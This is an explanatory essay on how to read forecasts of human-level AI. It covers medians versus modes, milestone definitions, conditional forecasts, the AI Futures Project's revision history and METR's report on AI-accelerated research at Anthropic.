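# Forecasting human-level AI for 2030 or 2035, and judging dates that keep receding

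## What a date for human-level AI states

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Companies, academics and forecasting groups publish dates for its arrival and often change them. Someone who said 2027 may later say 2030 and then 2035, and critics conclude that the date will always recede. Dates can also move closer. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away, and a few months later he put it at about 2030, give or take a year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compared the two dates in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Although the second date was earlier, a reader commented that nuclear fusion, too, is 5 to 10 years away and always will be.

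Other recent dates have also moved in both directions. The main forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and much earlier during 2026. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a date 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. So the dates do not always recede, but some have, and telling a sensible revision from an excuse takes some work.

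To interpret a forecast year for human-level AI, readers need to know the probability attached to it, the milestone it refers to, and what the forecaster assumed people would do in the meantime. If any of these changes, the date can move even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

### One forecast, several dates

A forecast of an arrival date is a probability distribution. It spreads 100% of the forecaster's belief over the possible dates, including very distant ones. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster spread it like this (the numbers are invented):

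| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| 2028 | 12% | 42% | 17% |
| 2029 | 7% | 49% | 12% |
| 2030 | 6% | 55% | 12% |
| 2031–2040 | 28%, spread evenly | 83% | |
| 2041–2080 | 17%, spread evenly | 100% | |

The modal year, or mode, is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. The running total passes 50% early in 2030, so the median is 2030. The mean is the average of all the years, weighted by probability, and it falls in 2035. The 17% chance of arrival after 2040, in the last row, accounts for nearly six of the nine years between 2026 and the mean.

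So 2027, 2030 and 2035 all describe this one forecast. Someone who heard them in three separate interviews would think the date had slipped by eight years, even though the forecaster had not changed any numbers.

The hazard rate is the chance that the milestone arrives in a particular year if it has not arrived before. It equals the year's probability divided by the probability left at the start of that year. Seen from January 2026, the chance of arrival in 2029 is 7%. If 2026, 2027 and 2028 pass without the milestone, only 58% of the original probability remains. The chance of arrival in 2029, seen from the start of that year, is then 7 divided by 58, or about 12%.

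Real forecasts lean towards late dates in the same way. By February 2025, 1,499 people had submitted probabilities for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The site's combined forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038, so the 75% date was more than twice as far from the median as the 25% date. It also gave a 1.7% chance to dates after 2199. If that 1.7% were all placed in the year 3000, it would make the mean about 16 years later, which is a good reason to quote medians.

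In *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave an even more lopsided forecast for the automation of coding, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. The project told a reader that this is partly because it expects computing power and the human research workforce to grow more slowly in later years, so a forecast that moves later also spreads over more years. A forecaster who moves a date later may therefore be less sure of the new date than the old one.

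Newspapers have already confused these statistics. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described an explosive acceleration of AI in the year its authors thought most likely. When the group released a new model that December, several newspapers reported that its forecasters had delayed their prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the articles had compared the old modal year with an output of the new model. Some had also credited Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's best-known author, with a date that came from Lifland's settings. That output was the date the model gives when every input is set to its own median, which can differ a good deal from the median of many simulated runs. Both forecasters' medians did move later, by roughly two and a half and three and a half years. But in a distribution with a long late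 tail, the mode comes before the median, so comparing an old mode with a new median exaggerates the delay.

The way a survey asks for the distribution also affects the date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked half of its respondents how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities of a milestone, and asked the other half how probable the milestone was within fixed numbers of years. For the same milestone, the first group's median was 17 years ahead and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, and they combined the two with equal weight.

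### Arrival of what?

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term AGI because it considers it too vague, and instead forecasts a series of narrower milestones. Academic surveys and Metaculus use different ones. The table is ordered from least to most demanding, except for the last row, which does not fit on the same scale.

| Milestone | AI has reached it when |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
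| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |
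| Metaculus's general AI | a single system passes four set tests and its makers announce it |

An Automated Coder only needs to be good at coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher must qualify as an Automated Coder and also match the best human researchers in research taste, which means choosing what to investigate, picking the experiments and learning from the results. TED-AI extends this from AI research to nearly all mental work. For modelling purposes, the AI Futures Project counts a system as TED-AI if, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It need not do them all at once, since there might not be enough computers to run that many copies.

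HLMI is a stricter standard, because "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house, and the machine has to be cheaper than the worker as well as better. Grace and colleagues told respondents to set aside tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what would be adopted. The respondents' median was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, although the second seems to be the same milestone counted by occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and cannot explain it. Respondents may have grown more cautious after thinking about truck drivers and surgeons one by one, as the survey had them do before the question on full automation, or they may have imagined adoption despite the instructions. The 69-year gap, which came from a change of wording, is far larger than any of the revisions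 that critics complain about.

The Metaculus question requires a single system that can pass four tests. It must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a model car, do well on a wide-ranging question-and-answer test and solve programming problems. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these terms for a parallel market. An AI might take over all research at an AI company and still fail because it lacks robotic skill, or it might pass all four tests and be a mediocre researcher. The question also requires a public announcement, so a system that a company kept secret would not count.

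Two dates that seem to conflict may therefore be compatible. Around the turn of 2026, Lifland's median forecasts were mid-2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI. Hassabis's definition in January 2026 was stricter than TED-AI, requiring a system that had physical skill and could produce a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. The later remark about 2030, as Marcus quotes it, came without a definition, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between the two dates was a change of mind. Some dates refer to AI's effects rather than its capabilities. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people also use "timelines" for the time until AI has some effect in the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome.

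### What will happen, and what would happen without a slowdown

Some forecasters give the date they expect the milestone to arrive, allowing for laws, wars and changes of mind, while others give the date it would arrive if nobody held the work back, which is a conditional forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the difference with elections. The chance that a party will win is an ordinary forecast, and the chance of a stock market crash if it wins is a conditional one.

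In an invented example, a forecaster sees a 60% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030 if there is no deliberate slowdown, a 20% chance if there is one, and a 25% chance of a slowdown. The overall chance is three quarters of 60% plus one quarter of 20%, or 50%. The forecaster's ordinary median is therefore the end of 2030, while the median conditional on no slowdown is earlier. If the chance of a slowdown rises to 50%, the overall chance by the end of 2030 falls to 40% and the ordinary median moves later, even though the forecaster's view of the technology has not changed.

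At first the AI Futures Project did not say clearly whether its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admits that the group's supplementary notes had implied they did, while some of the forecasters had assumed there would be no such slowdowns. Since August 2026 all of its dates have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies impose a serious slowdown and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the forecast will not have failed, but it will be very hard to score because people will have to argue over how much slowing counts as substantial.

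A conditional forecast describes the cases in which its condition holds, and those cases may be unusual in other ways. Companies and governments are more likely to leave AI alone if its progress looks unimpressive, so the futures with no slowdown would include a larger share in which AI was advancing slowly anyway. The average date across those futures would be later than the date forecast for the world as it is, with interference ruled out. The August wording, "as fast as is technically feasible", is closer to a forecast with interference ruled out. Readers who want to know what a pause would achieve also need that forecast, because it isolates the effect of the slowdown itself.

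### Updating and motivated drift

When two dates use the same statistic, milestone and condition, the difference between them is a real revision, and one can ask what caused it.

Updating means changing a forecast because of new evidence or better reasoning. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, chiefly because new models were completing longer coding tasks than the forecasters had expected in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project had moved its dates later, and it wrote that improvements to its model had changed its views more than new evidence had. The older model, for instance, had not properly accounted for software research getting harder as the easy gains run out. Correcting such a mistake is a good reason to revise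 a forecast, but the mistake is also a reason to trust the earlier date less, and perhaps the next model too.

Motivated drift occurs when a forecaster revises a date because of what they want to be true or to have said. Someone whose predicted year is about to pass can avoid being plainly wrong by moving the date later. Someone who is raising money, or who wants governments to act quickly, has a reason to move the date earlier. Motive can also lead a forecaster to leave a date unchanged. The AI Futures Project conceded in August 2026 that its forecasters might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their model's inputs. They had tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen results from a simplified version of the model before settling some of the inputs.

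A single revision seldom shows whether forecasters were responding to evidence or drifting for other reasons. When forecasts moved sharply nearer in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues attributed the change mainly to a METR report that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Zvi agreed with the direction but thought many of that month's revisions were overdue, since people could have drawn the same conclusion months earlier from what the companies were already reporting. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thought the forecasts themselves were mistaken, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts project, and the gap is widening. Naam made a point of calling the forecasters honest. People can be slow or wrong without motivated reasoning,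 and a late correction can look much like drift.

To judge a date that has moved, a reader can first collect the forecaster's dates for one milestone, in one statistic and under one condition, along with the reasons given at the time. The next step is to work out how far the date should have receded simply because time passed without the milestone arriving. The reader can then test whether anyone could have predicted the rest of the movement, and look for motives, changed definitions and forecasters who have dropped out of view. Before choosing between 2030 and 2035, the reader should also check how older predictions of this kind turned out and how the forecaster has scored on settled questions.

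## Assembling the record: two forecasters' dates and their reasons, 2018 to 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have already collected much of the record of their own forecasts. In January 2026, after newspapers reported a delay in its prediction, AI Futures Project published every median date for AGI that the two could recover from old posts, survey answers and Metaculus entries. Most of the dates come with a quotation or a reason. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has followed the field since about 2013, and Lifland since 2018. Both now use AGI to mean TED-AI.

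| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Early to mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
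| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The April 2026 dates come from subtracting the year and a half by which both medians moved that spring. For November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of probabilities instead of a median. The median falls before the end of 2027 at 65% and after it at 35%. The August 2026 update led with the automation of coding, so its dates are in a separate table below.

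Over the whole period, both forecasters' dates moved much nearer. Every move to a later date happened between February 2025 and January 2026. During that year Kokotajlo's date only receded, while Lifland's came a year nearer in April 2025 and then receded by about four years.

### Entries that need care

The two oldest dates are guesses at Kokotajlo's median by Lifland, who compiled the list. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, which Lifland thought "maybe means something like 2070 median". By early 2020 Kokotajlo had raised the 30% to 40%, which Lifland turned into a median of 2050. Getting a median from such an answer requires an assumption about how the remaining probability spreads over the years after 2040. With a constant hazard rate, the two medians would be about 2061 and 2047. So the size of the first revision, 20 years in the table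 and 14 with a constant hazard rate, depends on an assumption that Kokotajlo never stated.

In November 2020 Kokotajlo wrote of a 50% chance "that the point of no return will happen by 2030". This is the moment after which people can no longer change how the arrival of AI turns out. It could come before AGI, for example if a race between countries became impossible to stop. The apparent leap from 2050 to 2030 within a year therefore reflects both a change of mind and a change in what he was forecasting. Lifland's 2060 has a similar problem, because in 2021 he roughly shared the dates of Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who was forecasting "transformative AI", which people usually define by its effects on the world.

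Some entries are recollections. The 2029 date for August 2021 comes from a later remark about what Kokotajlo had believed while writing a story that summer. In December 2022 Kokotajlo wrote that the date had moved "somewhat" nearer since the story, but didn't give a new year. The 2027 date comes from later statements, including one in February 2025 that the median had been 2027 since 2022. Even the career dates conflict, with Kokotajlo joining OpenAI in early 2022 according to one quotation and in late 2022 according to the note to the next entry. A date that a forecaster wrote down at the time deserves more weight than one recalled years later, because people who know how things turned out can misremember what they used to think.

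Rounding also creates small shifts in the dates. When a forecaster had named only a year, Lifland plotted the middle of it. Lifland's November 2025 forecast of "2035" therefore appears at mid-2035 on the group's graph, and the January 2026 forecast of January 2035 appears half a year earlier, though Lifland's view may not have changed. Kokotajlo's move from "around 2030" to December 2030 could also be partly due to rounding.

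The switch in August 2026 to forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown may also have moved some dates. Any forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown would get an earlier date by dropping the allowance. The effect is probably small, because the group had given the matter little thought before August, but nobody can now separate it from the other changes in dates that summer.

### How newspapers lengthened the delay

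In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on a podcast about AI safety, Lifland explained that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing the scenario but had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025. They kept 2027 because changing the year would have required a lot of rewriting, and nearly everyone on the team still thought it was at or close to the most likely year. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI in its podcast, notes that the writers expected a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder, about a year and a half later than in the scenario.

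The Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post compared this modal year with a date from the new model, and the Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. Measured from 2027, Kokotajlo's median for AGI seems to have slipped by three and a half years instead of two and a half. The error is larger for Lifland, whose median was already 2031 when the scenario came out, so about four years of any gap between "2027" and a later Lifland date did not come from a change of mind.

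The Guardian, the Mirror and the business magazine Inc. also implied that AI Futures Project had been confident about 2027, although it had stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario. But the group accepts some of the blame for the other mistake, because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new modal year, and a journalist would have had to hunt for two comparable numbers.

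### Sorting the reasons

The forecasters gave a reason for most of the later revisions. In the table below, "observation" means something new the forecaster saw happen, and "model change" means a new or corrected method of calculating the date. The last column covers other people's opinions and arguments.

| Revision | Observations | Model changes | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2060 to 2050 (July 2022) | Unexpectedly fast progress on two standard tests | | |
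| Lifland, 2050 to 2038 (January 2024) | Probably GPT-4 | | Probably an earlier date from Ajeya Cotra |
| Lifland, 2038 to 2035 (mid-2024) | | | Time spent with people who had earlier dates |
| Lifland, 2035 to 2032 (December 2024) | High scores on research engineering tasks | Early versions of the *AI 2027* model | |
| Kokotajlo, 2027 to 2028 (February 2025) | Slower gains from pretraining | A new forecasting method | Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who devised the method |
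| Lifland, 2032 to 2031 (April 2025) | | Results of the *AI 2027* model | |
| Lifland, 2031 to 2033 (July 2025) | Evidence that AI tools slowed programmers | Corrections to that model | |
| Kokotajlo, 2028 to end of 2029 (August 2025) | | | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| Kokotajlo, end of 2029 to 2030 (November 2025) | Events moving more slowly than in *AI 2027* | | |
| Lifland, 2033 to 2035 (November 2025) | | Early results of the rebuilt model | |
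| Both, a year and a half earlier (April 2026) | Longer coding tasks, and coding agents in wide use | A lower threshold for automating coding | Company researchers who stood by early dates |
| Both, to the November 2026 forecast | METR's report on Anthropic | Simulations narrowed to match it | |

Some reasons belong in more than one column. Kokotajlo said the new method was the main cause of the February 2025 revision, but added that the method had probably seemed convincing because of the slowdown in pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from huge amounts of text. Forecasting models also take observations as inputs, so a forecasting model may give an earlier date just because recent AI systems have done well.

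The reasons for the largest moves are the least clear. Lifland has forgotten exactly what prompted the 12-year move to 2038, and names GPT-4 and the analyst Ajeya Cotra's revision as likely causes. Of the move to 2035 in mid-2024, Lifland remembers only being around people with earlier dates. In 2021 Lifland had deliberately discounted early dates, reasoning that working on AI and AI safety attracts people who already expect AGI soon. By 2024 Lifland was spending a lot of time among those people, and the record does not show whether they supplied new arguments or simply made early dates feel normal.

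The columns also show that the two series are not independent. Kokotajlo moved his date in February 2025 because of Lifland's work, and the two share an employer, a model and much of their evidence. When both dates move in the same direction, that should count for less than the same shift by two forecasters who worked separately.

### The later dates of 2025

At the start of 2025, many people in AI had just moved their dates earlier because of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they were much better than their predecessors at mathematics and coding. Companies train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer and the training strengthens whatever led to the right one. According to 80,000 Hours, people hoped the skills would carry over to messier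 work, such as organising an event, where a computer cannot check the result. During 2025 it became clear that they mostly did not. A senior employee at one AI company moved to a later date because such carry-over had looked like a plausible route to very rapid progress and no longer did.

The costs were discouraging too. More than two thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving the models longer to think. Companies could afford to raise thinking time from zero to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to raise it to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary use. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that, for the same amount of computing, this kind of reinforcement learning might be only a millionth as efficient as pretraining. 80,000 Hours later qualified both points. It noted the research group Epoch AI's reply that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls five-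 to tenfold a year, and it said that Ord's estimate relied on thin data from early models.

This explains the general mood better than it explains why the two forecasters changed their dates. Kokotajlo did mention pretraining and the slower pace of events, but most of the change in Lifland's dates that year came from finding faults in a model.

The *AI 2027* timelines model had two versions. One started from tests of research engineering and estimated how long it would take to close the gaps between those tests and real work. The other extended the trend in time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The most striking criticism concerned the time-horizon version.

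The forecasters had put roughly 40% of their weight on a curve along which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They started it at 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, so the second doubling takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. These times form a geometric series, and even infinitely many of them add up to only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. As a formula, with *t* in months and *H* in minutes:

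*H*(*t*) = 15 × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the bracket reaches zero and the time horizon becomes infinite. After that the formula produces complex numbers, as titotal found when he used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030.

The 45 months do not depend on how capable AI is at the start. A Reddit user reran the group's simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035. titotal accepted that a curve that reaches infinity could be a reasonable approximation for a short period, but found little evidence for this particular one. The 10% was one of the most influential numbers in the model, yet the forecasters used a single value instead of a range, so the simulations understated the uncertainty.

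titotal also examined the arguments for an accelerating curve. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. But if older models sat on the shelf for longer, then release dates make the recent pace of progress look faster than it was, and correcting for this would slow the trend. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Lifland had read the critique before publication to check its facts, disagreed with titotal about method, and promised several other changes. An updated model that came out while titotal was finishing the piece already dealt with some of the objections. In July Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033. The stated reasons were corrections to the model and "downlift", presumably a reference to METR's finding that month that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

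The group then rebuilt the model. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. According to 80,000 Hours, one to two years of the change in the forecasters' dates came from accounting for research getting harder.

The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's results, because Lifland had never fully believed the old model. In April 2025 its two versions had given medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland had said 2030, to allow for mistakes and missing factors. Lifland also adjusted the new model's results, moving the Automated Coder a year and a half later and TED-AI a year and a half earlier. TED-AI moved earlier because the model left out AI automating the design of computer hardware and then much of the economy, both of which would speed up the later stages. A record of forecasts therefore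 needs to keep a model's output separate from the forecaster's overall judgement, so that a difference between the two isn't mistaken for a change in the forecaster's view.

In August 2026, Lifland was glad of the old discount because 2030 now seemed closer to the truth than the old model's December 2028. Three months later, Lifland was forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

### The earlier dates of spring and summer 2026

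80,000 Hours recorded its explanation of the 2025 delays on 29 January 2026 and added an update in February because opinion had already reversed. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and both models were much better at long coding jobs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become popular over the winter holidays with both programmers and people who could not program. A Google engineer reported that her team had worked on a system for a year, and that Claude Code built a comparable prototype in one hour.

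80,000 Hours suspected that opinion had overshot in both directions. It pointed out that a steadily improving tool can become worth using, at which point adoption jumps even though the tool is improving no faster. In February it did not know whether the underlying progress had accelerated.

The forecasters put more weight on measured performance. In April, AI Futures Project switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements and added results from three recent models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland put it at 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that change alone would bring the date about six months nearer, so part of the April revision came from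 lowering the requirement.

The dates for the Automated Coder moved as follows.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first row uses the starting dates given in the April update. Lifland's forecast in the December model announcement was mid-2032, a few months later than his starting date in that row.

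For its August forecast, AI Futures Project wanted a measure that did not depend on time horizons, since nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. It chose coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. In the full model, the doublings speed up as AI takes over more of the work.

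Kokotajlo based his estimates of the current uplift and its doubling time on shaky evidence. For the current uplift, he weighed a METR study that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, a survey of Anthropic employees whose answers averaged 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 from Greenblatt for AI research work as a whole. METR thought its own figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A similar Anthropic survey seven months earlier had given 1.25, and the rise to 4 suggested a doubling time of two to four months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

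Lifland and Kokotajlo differed more about the distant future than about the next year. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030. Lifland gave a 90% chance only by October 2070, but a 10% chance by June 2027.

### November 2026: METR's report on Anthropic

Three months later the group made its sharpest change to its forecast since publishing *AI 2027*. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw data on training and computing power, saw results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

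Anthropic combines its models' results on many tests into a single score, an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and rose by about 29 points over the following year. METR put the ratio of the new pace to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic had made nearly two years of progress in one at the earlier pace. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and that the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

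METR then asked what had caused the acceleration, which began in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Factors besides AI probably contributed at first. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers and only occasionally by working alone.

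Lifland and colleagues calculated that these figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Roughly, progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Their August forecasts had made an AI speedup that large in November very unlikely, with a chance of under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and saw only the public version. AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training. If each had contributed half of the progress and computing power kept growing at the old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of two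 to three times.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the output of research grows with the square root of labour if experiments stay the same. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast to make software improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the present speed-up is about tenfold. Anthropic's employees had put it at about twelvefold in informal polls, but METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence, so they lend little support to Cotra's guess. People had answered with little thought, and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

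Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn METR's estimate into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the employees' reports of their speed-up gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI was doing gave late 2027. The group also used its existing model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of those, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May gave later dates, because in most of the futures that matched the November figure, AI's contribution had been growing faster than those two figures imply.

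In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and nobody else in the group had expected it sooner. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

The methods agree fairly well, but most start from data about one company. The filtered simulations are also a small minority of the model's runs, and the model's forecast had just been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but could not settle on an explanation, so they did not know whether the model's predictions for the following months were any better. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but thought it would be surprising if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

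Zvi's view that many of the revisions were overdue has some support. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. Yet six weeks before the report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

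The most serious objection is that outsiders cannot check the report. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes METR's grounds for ruling out training compute, its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, and its analysis of what might slow progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He defends them in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

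METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Access to the full evidence would not settle everything, because METR wrote that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders cannot reproduce the main trend from released models. Using only those models, Zvi says, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that only Anthropic and METR had tested.

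METR also warned that its ratio could mislead, because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful AI has become for other work. Naam made a similar complaint about benchmarks in general, but used hardly any data from Anthropic because the company had not published figures on its everyday work like those from OpenAI and Google.

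## How far a date should recede because time has passed

If time passes without a milestone arriving, and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median date has to move later. This accounts for part of any delay, including a move from 2027 to 2031 that a reader criticized in December 2025. The reader told the AI Futures Project that the slowdown was so drastic that the forecasters had lost some trust.

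A forecaster's median date can recede by years as time passes, even if their opinions about AI don't change. The invented forecast from January 2026 put 10% on 2026, 20% on 2027 and 12% on 2028, with a median early in 2030. If 2026 passes without human-level AI, 90% of the original probability remains, and the median moves to the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without it too, 70% remains and the median moves to mid-2034. After another such year, the median is in the autumn of 2036, more than six years later than the original date.

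### The rate

Let *S*(*t*) be the chance, under the original forecast, that the milestone has not arrived by time *t*. For someone at time *t* who is still waiting, the chance of still waiting at a later time *m* is *S*(*m*)/*S*(*t*). The median is the date at which that chance is one half, so

*S*(*m*) = *S*(*t*)/2

As time passes, *S*(*t*) shrinks, and *S*(*m*) has to shrink in the same proportion to remain half of it. The proportion lost per year at any moment is the hazard rate *h* at that moment. Over a short time d*t*, *S*(*t*) loses the proportion *h*(*t*) d*t*. If the median moves by d*m*, *S*(*m*) loses the proportion *h*(*m*) d*m*. Setting the two equal gives

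d*m*/d*t* = *h*(*t*)/*h*(*m*)

So the median moves later, in years per year, by the current hazard rate divided by the hazard rate the forecaster expects at the median date. The same formula holds for the 25% or 75% date, if we divide by the hazard rate expected at that date instead. Since a hazard rate cannot be negative, waiting alone never makes a date earlier. The date stays the same only if the forecaster had thought arrival impossible in the time that has just passed.

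How far the date should recede depends on the shape of the forecast. Here are three shapes, each as of January 2026 and again after two years without human-level AI.

| Shape of the forecast | Median in January 2026 | Median in January 2028 | Years per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year | December 2032 | December 2034 | 1 |
| Uniform from the start of 2026 to the start of 2034 | January 2030 | January 2031 | ½ |
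| Pareto, counting from 1956 | 2096 | 2100 | 2 |

With a constant hazard rate, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the date recedes one year per year. At a rate of 0.1 a year, which gives a 9.5% chance in each calendar year, the median wait is always 6.9 years. This forecaster will say "about seven years away" every year until the milestone arrives, and those forecasts will be consistent with each other.

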